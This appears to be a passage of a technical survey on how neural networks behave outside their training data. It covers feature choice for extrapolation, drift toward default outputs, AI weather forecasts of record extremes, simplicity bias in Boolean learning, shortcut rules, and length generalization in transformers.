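Xu and colleagues tested both versions on graphs with unseen sizes, structures and edge lengths. The version with the minimum built in extrapolated much better, although the difference was smaller on graphs like those in training. They saw a similar improvement when predicting how bodies move under gravity. The pull of one body on another depends on the first body's mass times the displacement between them, divided by the cube of the distance. When the network received this quantity as an input, it had only linear steps left to learn.

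### Inputs that turn extrapolation into interpolation

Changing how the input is represented can greatly change what a network outputs beyond its training range, even when the training error stays the same. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. They measured the average error as a percentage of the average size of the target, so always outputting zero would give an error of 100%. When the input was x, the error was 0.3% in the training range and 155.9% in the test range. When the inputs were sin x and cos x, an otherwise identical network had an error of 0.3% in both ranges.

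The pair (cos x, sin x) is a point on a circle, and it goes around exactly once as x increases from −π to π. The point at x = 4 is the same as at x = 4 − 2π, or about −2.28, which lies in the training window. The network receives identical inputs for both values of x, so it must return identical outputs. Every test input has such a counterpart, so extrapolation in x becomes interpolation on the circle. The experiment is easy because one of the network's two inputs is already the answer, but the same argument covers any function that repeats every 2π.

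A network with these inputs must continue any other function incorrectly. The degree-nine Taylor polynomial of sin x stays within about 1% of sin x on the training window but rises to about 800 at x = 3π. Aguilar and colleagues scored the circle network's predictions against this polynomial and found an error of 99.8% outside the window.

Pretrained models showed the same dependence on inputs. TabPFN predicts from a table of examples that the user supplies, without changing its weights. Its error outside the window was 226.2% when the table contained x and 0.1% when it contained sin x and cos x. TimesFM, a pretrained model for forecasting time series, had an error of 8.9% from the series alone and 1.0% with the extra columns. When the series came from the polynomial, TimesFM still continued it much like a sine wave, apparently because its training had biased it toward repeating patterns.

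Some transformations simplify the target without bringing new inputs into the training range. In another experiment, the target was x² with noise, the training inputs lay between 1 and 2, and the test inputs went up to 10. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns the target into a straight line. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2% outside the training range, because it continues straight lines. TabPFN's error was 85.4%, no better than with the original numbers. The logarithm of x was at most 0.69 in training but reached 2.30 in testing, and TabPFN's predictions stay within the range of the outputs it was given.

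Data on real planets gave a similar result. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars and tested them on 481 planets farther out. The error of linear regression on the logarithms was 3.8%. A neural network's error was 60.9% with the same logarithms and 79.0% with the original quantities.

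Bringing new inputs into the range of the training data can also work for images. Hospitals stain tissue slides in different colors, and a network trained to detect tumors in slides from three hospitals did much worse on slides from another, scoring 0.754 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Converting every slide to the same stain colors raised the score to 0.984. A simpler correction, standardizing the colors within each image, worked equally well.

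Partly correct features are risky because the error on the training window may not show that they are wrong. For a target with several periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network sine and cosine features whose frequency was 10% too low. Outside the window, the error was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the correct features. Inside the window, it was 0.004, half the error for the correct features. In another test, the target depended on four periodic inputs together, and supplying the correct features for only some of them gave worse results than supplying none.

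A better way to choose features is to set aside a strip of data just beyond the training window, train each candidate on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the strip. This method chose the circle features in all 300 sine-wave trials, while cross-validation sometimes failed. The strip has to be wide enough for the candidates' predictions to diverge noticeably.

### Drift toward a default answer

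Unlike unusually large numbers, unfamiliar photographs have pixel values within the same limits as those of the training images. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that network outputs on such high-dimensional inputs tend to drift toward a constant as the inputs become less familiar. The constant is usually close to the optimal constant solution, the output that gives the lowest average training loss when used for every input. With squared error, this is the average training label. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, it is the share of each class in the training data.

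The experiments covered eight datasets, three losses, and both convolutional networks and transformers. Some networks were trained on photographs and tested on sketches of the same kinds of object, and others were trained on skin images from one country and tested on images from another. To measure how much the new inputs differed from the training inputs, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The more easily it could do so, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the optimal constant solution.

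An alternative explanation is that unfamiliar inputs make every output smaller. The third loss can test this because networks trained with it predict a mean and a spread for each input. Their optimal constant solution has a large spread because it must cover all the labels. The predicted spread increased on unfamiliar inputs, which supports a drift toward the constant rather than toward zero.

The evidence from product reviews is weaker. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the misclassified reviews from new users. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may have exaggerated the drift.

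The proposed explanation is that a network's internal representations shrink when the input is unfamiliar. Each layer multiplies its representation by a matrix of weights and adds constants. Representations of training inputs mostly point in directions to which the matrix responds strongly. Representations of unfamiliar inputs align less with those directions, so they shrink, and the shrinkage compounds in later layers until the output depends mainly on the added constants. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the representation near the end were zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution.

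In a theoretical analysis of a simplified deep ReLU network for two classes, training tends toward weight matrices that respond to little more than one direction, so a representation that misses this direction in any layer produces a small output. The constant added at the end depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. It matches the optimal constant solution if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, but the theory does not guarantee that they do.

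Adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors, are an exception to the drift toward the constant. They moved a digit classifier's outputs farther from the constant and made its internal representations larger. A likely reason is that the search for such inputs finds changes that align well with the weights. Another exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates toward the constant, but adding speckled noise raised them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treated the rough texture as wrinkles. They do not yet know in general when the drift will occur.

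### Large inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Some networks' outputs keep growing in a straight line and others' settle at a constant, two results that seem to conflict. Rocha and colleagues attribute them to different kinds of network. Probabilities can't exceed 1, and normalization layers limit the size of internal signals, whereas a regression network with few inputs and no normalization has neither limit. This probably explains part of the difference. But Kang and colleagues also found that representations shrink in networks without normalization, and that outputs drift toward a constant in networks trained with squared error, even though those outputs have no upper limit.

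Another possible explanation separates an input's size from its direction, though this is an inference that neither group has tested. In the simplified networks that Kang and colleagues analyze, doubling the input doubles the output, apart from the constant added at the end. The output is therefore linear along every ray from the origin, as in Xu and colleagues' theorem. Kang and colleagues' result, which covers inputs of limited size, suggests that the slope is small in unfamiliar directions.

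Suppose a network outputs 5 by default, and its output rises with input size at a slope of 3 in a familiar direction and 0.1 in an unfamiliar one. For inputs of size 1, it outputs 8 in the familiar direction and 5.1 in the unfamiliar one, so it seems to have returned to its default on the unfamiliar input. For inputs of size 100, it outputs 305 and 15, so even the unfamiliar input now gives an output well away from the default. If a network's only input is temperature, that input can move in just two directions, up and down. If training covered both, a new temperature can be unusual only in size, and linear continuation predicts the output better than drift toward the default does. The reverse is true for an unfamiliar photograph with ordinary pixel values, which is unusual in direction but not in size.

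One could test this by multiplying all the pixel values of an unfamiliar photograph by a large number. The output should move away from the default, unless a layer rescales its signals to a standard size.

### Designing the default to be cautious

An error can be harder to notice when a network returns a default answer than when it extrapolates linearly to an extreme value. For example, if a house-price model returns the average price for an unusual building, the estimate looks plausible. But the default depends on the loss and the labels, so a developer can choose these to make the default safe.

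Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers that could abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. The network learned to predict the reward for each option, and the system chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the optimal constant solution is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. As inputs become less familiar, the predictions drift toward these values and the system abstains more often.

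Kang and colleagues compared this reward predictor with a standard classifier on four datasets. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. The standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

This comparison favors the reward predictor somewhat. Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 80%, so a user could ignore any answer the standard classifier gives with less than 80% confidence. If the classifier's outputs drifted to the class shares, its confidence would be 10%, and the user would ignore its answer. Both methods depend on this drift, so neither is reliable when it doesn't occur, as with the adversarial digits. Ensembles of networks, another common safeguard, can also give wrong answers with high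 confidence.

### Weather without precedent

To test weather models on storms stronger than any in training, researchers can remove the strongest storms from the training data. Qiang Sun and colleagues did this in 2025 with an AI model called FourCastNet. They trained one version without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 and tested it on category 5 storms. It forecast ordinary weather about as well as the version trained on all the data but failed on the category 5 storms. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there. It could apparently transfer what it had learned from strong storms in other basins, but it couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

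The Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* (October 2026) also attributes successful forecasts of locally unprecedented events to what the models learned from other regions. Such events combine things the models have seen only separately in training, such as London and a temperature typical of Baghdad.

Forecasts of real records are harder to interpret. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), the study of the 2018 and 2020 records described earlier, the AI models underestimated new records, and by more when those broke the old ones by a wider margin. Zhongwei Zhang, the study's first author, says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling". Linear continuation would not produce a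 ceiling, but leveling off or drifting toward an average could.

*Beyond the record* objects to judging models by single best-guess forecasts, and this objection also explains why the shortfall would grow with the margin even if the model's output had no ceiling. Suppose the possible temperatures on a certain kind of day follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The ideal single forecast is 38. On the days that exceed 40 degrees, the average temperature is about 41, so the forecast appears 3 degrees too low. On those that exceed 42, the average is nearly 43, so the forecast appears almost 5 degrees too low. The shortfall grows because the evaluator has selected more extreme outcomes while the forecast has stayed at 38.

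Newer models avoid this problem by producing an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts that can be used to estimate probabilities. *Beyond the record* compares four AI ensembles with the European physics-based ensemble on land weather in 2022, using a score that penalizes both missed records and false alarms. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores were 18% to 34% better with the threshold set at the old record, and 55% to 62% better with it set two standard deviations higher. The standard deviation measures how much the local monthly maximum varies from year to year.

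Much of this advantage came from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat beyond the more extreme threshold about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 observations exceeded that threshold, and WeatherNext 2, a leading AI model, forecast them about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble did. The results are stronger evidence that the AI models assign sensible probabilities to extreme heat than that they forecast it well when it occurs.

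The AI models may also have benefited because the main comparison used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which all four had trained. But *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for AI ensembles in every region and at every lead time considered, and measurements from weather stations confirmed it. The paper also reports that the AI models missed fewer records.

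The scoring method explains much of the remaining disagreement. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the leading physics-based model predicts records far more often than single-forecast AI models do. It therefore tends to score better when evaluators count only records that occurred, while AI models tend to score better when false alarms count heavily. The paper concludes that the forecasts contain similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) first applies the same statistical correction to all the forecasts, and finds that the AI models then have greater potential accuracy on records.

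AI models do less well on extreme wind. In *Beyond the record*, the four AI ensembles' advantage on wind records shrank or disappeared at longer lead times and more extreme thresholds, and one of the four was worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones. For storms in 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN model forecast locations better than the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of 41 cases. But FGN and another AI model, GenCast, underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

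The training data may explain part of this shortfall. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and both AI models learned mainly from it. Even a model that had learned ERA5 perfectly would forecast winds that are too weak, including for storms well within its training range. Both models' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on data with stronger winds.

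## Which rule a network learns when several fit the training data

Some of the clearest predictions about off-distribution behavior concern networks whose inputs are all yes-or-no values. These inputs can differ from the training data only by containing a value, or a combination of values, that never occurred in it, and not by being unusually large, as a record temperature is. Several rules usually fit the training data but disagree about the missing inputs. For small problems, one can write down these rules and work out which one training tends to produce.

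### Degree and sensitivity

If we write yes as 1 and no as −1, any function of binary inputs is a sum of products of those inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. For example, the majority vote of three people is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2.

With votes of 1, 1 and −1, the sum of the votes is 1 and their product is −1, so the result is 1.

The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, and the degree of a function is the highest degree among its products. The majority function above has degree 3. Degree plays the same role for binary inputs as frequency does for continuous ones. Flipping any input in a product reverses the product's sign, so a product of many inputs reverses after almost any small change, much as a high-frequency wave does.

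A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that would change the output. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. With three voters, no single flip changes the result of a unanimous vote, but either member of a two-to-one majority could change the result by switching sides. Six of the eight possible votes are split, so the average sensitivity is 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5. Squaring each coefficient, multiplying by the degree of its product and adding up the results gives the same number: ¼ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 1.5. A function with low average sensitivity therefore has most of its weight on products of low degree.

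*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) compares the average sensitivity of three functions of N inputs. For parity, the product of all the inputs, it is N, because flipping any input changes the output. For the function that returns the first input, it is 1. For majority, it grows like the square root of N, because a single flip can change the result only when the vote is close.

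### The minimum-degree interpolator

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, withhold part of the input space, train a network on everything else until it fits, and test it on the withheld part. Because the network has seen all the other inputs, its errors can't come from a shortage of examples and depend only on which of the fitting rules training selected.

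Suppose the target is x₁x₂, and x₁ is always 1 in training. Then x₁x₂ and x₂ agree on every training example, and so does any mixture of the form

(1 − a) · x₂ + a · x₁x₂.

Abbe and colleagues predict that training will select the minimum-degree interpolator. Of all the functions that fit the training data, this is the one with the least squared weight on products of the highest degree, with ties broken by the weight on the next-highest degree, and so on. In this example it is x₂. A network that has learned x₂ is wrong on every input where x₁ = −1, because the correct answer there is −x₂.

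The preference is easiest to explain in a random features model, a two-layer network whose hidden units keep their random initial weights while training adjusts only the output weights. With d inputs, a hidden unit's response contains a little of each product, and the squared amount shrinks like 1/dᵏ for products of degree k. A high-degree product therefore requires larger output weights, and gradient descent from zero finds the interpolator with the smallest ones. If the squared amounts are exactly 1/dᵏ, the cost of the mixture above is

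(1 − a)² · d + a² · d²,

which is lowest at a = 1/(d + 1). With 15 inputs, a is about 0.06. When x₁ = −1, the network then outputs about 0.88x₂ instead of −x₂. This cost works like the penalty on high frequencies for continuous inputs.

A network that learns the minimum-degree interpolator need not be wrong on every withheld input. Suppose the target is the majority of three voters, and the first two never both vote −1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is

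(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2,

which has degree 2 instead of 3. If the first two voters do both vote −1, it returns 2x₃ − 1. When the third voter agrees with them, this is −3, which at least has the right sign. When the third voter disagrees, it is 1, so the function declares the lone voter the winner.

Abbe and colleagues prove the preference for random features models with suitable activation functions, provided that the target depends on a fixed number of inputs as the total number grows. For ReLU they find a weaker form. They also prove the preference for two kinds of linear network, but only when the target is linear and a single input is constant in training. For example, if the target is x₁ + x₂ and x₁ is always 1 in training, such a network learns something close to 1 + x₂.

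For transformers, the evidence is only experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers in which every position can attend to every other, using all permitted combinations of 15 inputs. For each of three targets, the learned function was very close to the minimum-degree interpolator. This held even for a target that stays the same when all the inputs shift by one place, although its minimum-degree interpolator lacks that symmetry. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers learned mixtures that kept part of the higher-degree product.

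Some transformers were exceptions too. In most language models, each position can use information only from earlier ones. When Abbe and colleagues imposed this restriction and left out the usual information about position, a depended on where the two relevant inputs were placed. It stayed near zero for most placements but was 0.55 when the relevant inputs came first and the first of them was constant. That value implies an output of about −0.1x₂ on withheld inputs, which has the right sign but is close to zero. With the position information restored, a was 0.17 for this placement and at most 0.02 for the others.

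Irrelevant inputs also affected which function the network learned. A transformer that received only the four inputs of a four-way product, one of them constant, came close to learning the true function. When it also received a few inputs that had no effect on the answer, it learned the lower-degree product instead. Real tasks usually have many irrelevant inputs, so the preference for low degree is probably the better default prediction.

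### Why transformers favor insensitive functions

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. With random weights, transformers tended to compute less sensitive functions than LSTMs did. During training, both learned low-sensitivity functions first, and the transformers ended up with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. When the target depended on only a few inputs and some training labels were wrong, the transformers generalized almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new inputs.

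Transformers can represent sensitive functions, but Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that the weight settings that do so are isolated. If the input is long enough, a tiny change to the weights of a highly sensitive transformer tends to produce a very different function with much lower sensitivity. Rahaman and colleagues saw a similar effect with waves, where small random changes to the weights removed the high frequencies first.

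One reason is that each position in a transformer's attention layer receives a weighted average over all positions. If N inputs have similar attention weights, flipping one moves the average by only about 1/N. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, can amplify this small change, but Kövér and colleagues show that for any given long input, only a small share of settings of the network's weights amplify it enough to matter.

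It follows that a transformer with random weights will almost surely have some inputs at which flipping any single bit leaves its answer unchanged, once the inputs are long enough. Parity has no such inputs, and neither does the function that returns the first bit, so a random transformer almost surely computes neither function on long enough inputs. Majority has very many such inputs, which may be why transformers learn it well. A randomly chosen function of many bits has about a 37% chance of having no such input, so the result doesn't follow merely from most functions being insensitive.

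The theorem concerns random weights and very long inputs, so it doesn't determine what training will achieve at ordinary lengths. In experiments by Kövér and colleagues, trained transformers learned both majority and the first-input function at moderate lengths but failed to learn parity. Average sensitivity alone would have predicted success on the first-input function, and the theorem rules out that success only for sufficiently long inputs.

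Researchers have also looked for low sensitivity outside binary problems. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that Vasudeva and colleagues found lower sensitivity is associated with better robustness and flatter minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely affect the loss.

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that average sensitivity gives an incomplete account of language models. They measured how strongly each of 256 tokens influenced the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. Only five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they carried at least half of it. The first and last tokens had the most.

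They propose a different measure, noise stability, which compares a function's outputs before and after all its inputs are slightly disturbed. If each disturbed input has a correlation of 0.9 with its original value, a product of k inputs has a correlation of 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.12 for a product of 20. A function can therefore be highly stable only if most of its weight is on low degrees. For four language models, the upper limits that noise stability gave on the weight at degree 15 and above were between a tenth and a half of those from average sensitivity. These models therefore seem to be even simpler, in this sense, than average sensitivity could show.

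### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues used synthetic datasets to show how a preference for simplicity can lead a network to learn a shortcut, a rule that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. Abbe and colleagues summarize the result by saying that networks may ignore complex features that predict the answer and rely only on simpler ones. Chang, Wang and Sun (*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, 2025) describe this result as evidence that too strong a preference for simplicity harms both off-distribution accuracy and resistance to adversarial inputs.

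Errors in the training inputs can make a shortcut more accurate than the true rule. Suppose a machine should stop only if three sensors all read 1, the correct readings are random, and each recorded reading is wrong 30% of the time. When all three recorded readings are 1, the chance that all three are correct is 0.7³, or about 34%. Never stopping is therefore the most accurate rule for the recorded data. If someone later repairs the sensors, a network that learned this rule will be wrong whenever all three read 1.

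Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, tested transformers on problems of this kind. They trained them on inputs with some bits flipped, kept the labels of the original inputs, and tested them on inputs without flipped bits. The transformers did well on parity of a few bits and on majority of an odd number of bits, for which the intended rule is also the best rule for noisy data. They usually failed on random functions of a few bits. Their accuracy on noisy validation data was close to the best possible, so validation did not reveal these failures.

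In most of these failures, the simpler rule was also more accurate on the noisy data, so any good learner might have chosen it. To test whether accuracy or low sensitivity explained the choice, Peters and colleagues constructed a target that was almost as accurate on noisy data as a much less sensitive rule. The transformers still learned the less sensitive rule. When the loss included a penalty for low sensitivity, they could learn the target, but only if the penalty had about the right strength. This is good evidence that the preference for insensitive functions caused the failure in that case. The remedy is hard to use in practice because one has to know that the intended rule is the more sensitive one.

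Degree and sensitivity are awkward measures for programs and written reasoning, where it is more natural to ask how many bits it takes to write a rule down. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, analyze a learner that always chooses the shortest rule that fits the training data. If a rule of L bits fits n independent examples, then with 95% confidence its error on new examples from the same distribution is at most

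(0.69 · L + 3) / n.

A 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 training examples is guaranteed to have an error of at most 0.7%. If a 500-bit shortcut also fits them, its bound is half that, 0.35%, so on the training distribution there is no reason to reject the shortcut.

Yang and colleagues give an example with graphs, which are points joined by lines. In training, the graph is either a single ring with two marked points opposite each other, or two separate rings with one marked point on each. The network has to recognize the first kind. The intended rule is that the marked points lie opposite each other on the same ring. But checking only whether the marked points are connected is simpler and gives the same answer on all the training graphs. This simpler rule gives the wrong answer when the marked points are neighbors on a single ring.

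The paper applies this reasoning to models that solve problems in steps. A chain-of-thought model writes all its intermediate work into one growing text and can use all of it at every step. A recursive model solves each subproblem in a fresh text and passes back only the answer. A chain-of-thought transformer can represent the recursive model's rule with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more weights, so it loses little on the training distribution. But the transformer can also represent shortcuts that use text from outside the current subproblem.

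Suppose the correct next step depends only on the subproblem's own text, and the shortest rule that reads only this text and fits the training data takes s bits. Yang and colleagues prove that if a chain-of-thought learner finds a fitting rule shorter than s bits, that rule gets at least one training subproblem right within the full text but wrong when given the subproblem alone. If the rule were right on every training subproblem alone, it could be used as a rule that reads only the subproblem and still fits the data, which contradicts the assumption that the shortest such rule takes s bits.

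The learner can therefore be perfect on the training distribution and still fail on a familiar subproblem. The theorem applies only if a strictly shorter shortcut exists, and none can exist if the training data also include each subproblem on its own. Adding such examples would be a natural precaution, although the learner might still use a shortcut in other contexts. Real training doesn't search for the shortest rule, so the theorem alone doesn't show that transformers behave this way.

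Yang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. They planted six shortcuts in the training data. In one, a number returned by an earlier step always equaled the final answer. This shortcut was visible to the chain-of-thought model but not to the recursive model. They then tested both models on expressions for which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

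The chain-of-thought models scored at least 99.7% on the training distribution with all six shortcuts. On the new expressions they scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and between 70% and 99% of their answers matched the shortcut. The recursive models scored between 86% and 99.7%, partly because the researchers had designed the experiment to hide the shortcuts from them. The chain-of-thought result is more informative, because those models could have learned the intended rule from the same data. Isolating subproblems can also hurt performance in other settings, because some subproblems depend on the surrounding text.

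### How varied data can remove a shortcut

Developers can also change the data so that the shortcut becomes harder to learn than the intended rule. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models on three-token patterns. Each problem shows one complete pattern, either ABA or ABB, and then the first two tokens of another. The model has to complete the second pattern by the same rule. For example, after "cup, tree, tree", the model should continue "lamp, fish" with "fish".

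In the most biased version of the training data, half of the vocabulary appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. A model could then identify the pattern from the third token alone, without comparing it with the earlier tokens. For example, if "tree" only plays role B, a pattern that ends in "tree" must be ABB. Li and Webb tested the models on problems that reversed these roles, so memorized associations between words and roles led to wrong answers.

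With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained on the fully biased data failed this test, although they were nearly perfect on new problems where tokens kept their familiar roles. Models with a larger vocabulary passed, even though every token in their training data had also appeared in only one role. Networks without attention layers showed the same pattern, so the effect doesn't depend on the transformer's design.

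Description length may explain this, although Li and Webb did not measure it. A list of token roles needs an entry for each token, so it is a hundred times as long for 10,000 tokens as for 100. The rule "check which earlier token matches the third one" stays the same length. A larger vocabulary can therefore make the intended rule the simpler of the two without adding any examples that contradict the shortcut.

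Adding rules had a similar effect to adding tokens. Li and Webb replaced a model's internal representation of role A with that of role B, or the reverse, and counted how often its answer changed to match. In models with 100 tokens and unbiased data, the answer changed to match 5% of the time after training on two rules and 95% after training on ten. The models trained on ten rules had apparently come to represent the roles themselves.

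This kind of variety wouldn't help with the target x₁x₂. If x₁ is always 1 in the training data, the simpler rule x₂ fits every example, however many there are. Only examples with x₁ = −1 can contradict it. If such examples are rare, repeating them may help, since a network learns more frequent patterns sooner.

In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on mathematics, repeating the examples that a smaller model had been slow to learn in a brief training run. This raised accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms. They attribute the gain to a weaker preference for simple features, which fits their theoretical analysis of a simplified transformer. They did not test whether the method removes a particular shortcut.

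### When a preference for simplicity helps

The same preference can be right for one task and wrong for another with identical training data. In the cat-and-dog example from Aaronson and colleagues, let x₁ be 1 for a red corner pixel and −1 for a yellow one, and let x₂ be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The sensible rule is x₂, and the rule that reverses its answer for a yellow pixel is x₁x₂. Abbe and colleagues' problem has the same two candidate rules, and x₁ is always 1 in training in both cases, so both rules fit the training data. A network that prefers x₂ labels the photographs correctly, but if the target is x₁x₂, it gives the wrong answer whenever x₁ is −1.

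A preference for simplicity therefore helps when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits. This seems to be true often enough to make the preference useful, and having no preference would be worse. *Neural Redshift*, by Damien Teney and co-authors, tests a network designed to favor no frequency over any other. Given 40% of a photograph's pixels, the network reproduced them perfectly, but the values it filled in for the rest looked essentially random. ReLU networks filled in smooth regions and blurred some fine detail.

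*Neural Redshift* proposes that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, which can be observed before training by giving the network random weights. An architecture should generalize best when this level is close to the complexity of the target function. On this view, ReLU networks work well because many practical targets are simple in the way that ReLU networks favor. The match is hard to check in advance because training shifts the network's complexity by a usually unpredictable amount, and the target's complexity may be unknown.

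Chang and colleagues looked for the best match in CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that relate images to text. They made the models simpler or more complex by changing the activation function or the scale of internal signals, and then fine-tuned them. They measured simplicity by how strongly a model responds to coarse features of an image compared with fine detail. This measure concerns frequencies within the image, so it is only indirectly related to the frequency of the function the model learns. Simpler models tended to be more accurate off-distribution, including on wildlife photographs, but more complex models were better at resisting adversarial attacks aimed directly at them.

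In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined whether one set of preferences can suit every task. They replaced the fixed curves in a transformer's layers, such as its activation function, with adjustable ones, tuned these for a particular task, then froze them and trained new models from scratch. On small algorithmic tasks, the tuned designs learned much faster than a standard transformer and often generalized better. On four-digit addition, they needed between a third and a half of the training time.

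Few of these gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer. On natural language and code, tuning helped only a little, but the gains carried over much better between datasets. Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer's inductive biases suit natural language better than code and suit algorithmic tasks poorly. A rule that is simple for a person who knows arithmetic may not be simple for a transformer to learn.

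Simplicity also depends on how the developer presents the inputs. Suppose the target is again x₁x₂ and x₁ is always 1 in training, but the network receives an additional input z, which equals x₁x₂. The target can now be written as z, which has degree 1, as does x₂, and the two are equal throughout training. The minimum-degree interpolator is (x₂ + z)/2, because splitting the weight equally minimizes the sum of squared coefficients. When x₁ = −1, x₂ and z have opposite signs, so the output is zero. Without z, the network would have learned x₂, which has the wrong sign at full magnitude on these inputs.

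## When transformers handle inputs longer than those in training

Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. It is an unusually clean test of off-distribution behavior because researchers know the true rule and can check every answer. They can also measure exactly how far a test input lies beyond the training data, which is rarely possible for photographs or medical scans.

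Transformers can handle longer inputs on some tasks but fail on others that seem about equally easy to a person. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained small transformers from scratch on copying, addition and parity (whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones). Models trained to copy strings of up to 40 symbols, all different, copied strings of 50 perfectly, but models trained on strings built from only two symbols, which therefore repeat, failed on longer ones. On addition and parity, the models did no better than chance once the inputs were five or more tokens longer than in training.

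### Positions that training never uses

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats a short binary input as a long one whose unused later positions are all set to 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is the function that fits the training data with the least weight on high-degree products. It ignores any position that is constant in training, because using that position would add weight without improving the fit. It therefore fails on every target that depends on the later positions. If transformers were biased only toward this interpolator, they would never generalize to longer inputs on such tasks.

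Chen and colleagues also prove a version of the two-worlds argument for this setting, showing that a learner can succeed only if its design already contains a suitable assumption about the later positions. Suppose the target is 4x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂ is always 1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is 4x₁ + 3, which is too high by 6 when x₂ = −1. But if the model receives only the combination 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the linear function that fits the training data is five times that combination, which equals the target everywhere. To choose this combination, the designer has to know the ratio of the two coefficients in advance. In the paper's version of this example, the model also receives 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂, which undoes the benefit because the fit with the smallest coefficients is then 4x₁ + 3 again.

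Transformers have a more general assumption built in, since they apply the same weights at every position. Zhou and colleagues tested this with the logical AND of 20 bits, which is 1 only if every bit is 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1. Half of the test inputs had a single zero among those five bits, and the rest had no zeros. The minimum-degree interpolator would always answer 1 and be right on half of the test inputs, but the transformer got them all right. A single attention layer can compute AND by checking for a zero anywhere in the input, and ignoring the last five positions would be harder. Zhou and colleagues note that ordinary fully connected networks, which have separate weights for each position, do not behave this way.

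The position encoding, which marks each token's position, can strengthen or weaken this sharing. Chen and colleagues study a simplified attention layer that looks only at positions. With absolute encodings, each position has its own learned vector, and training leaves the attention between unseen positions at zero. With relative encodings, attention depends only on the distance between two positions, so whatever the layer learns about positions 2 and 3 also applies to positions 102 and 103. The layer then generalizes exactly when every distance the target uses appeared in training. After training on inputs of up to five symbols, it can use the previous symbol at any input length, but not the symbol seven places back.

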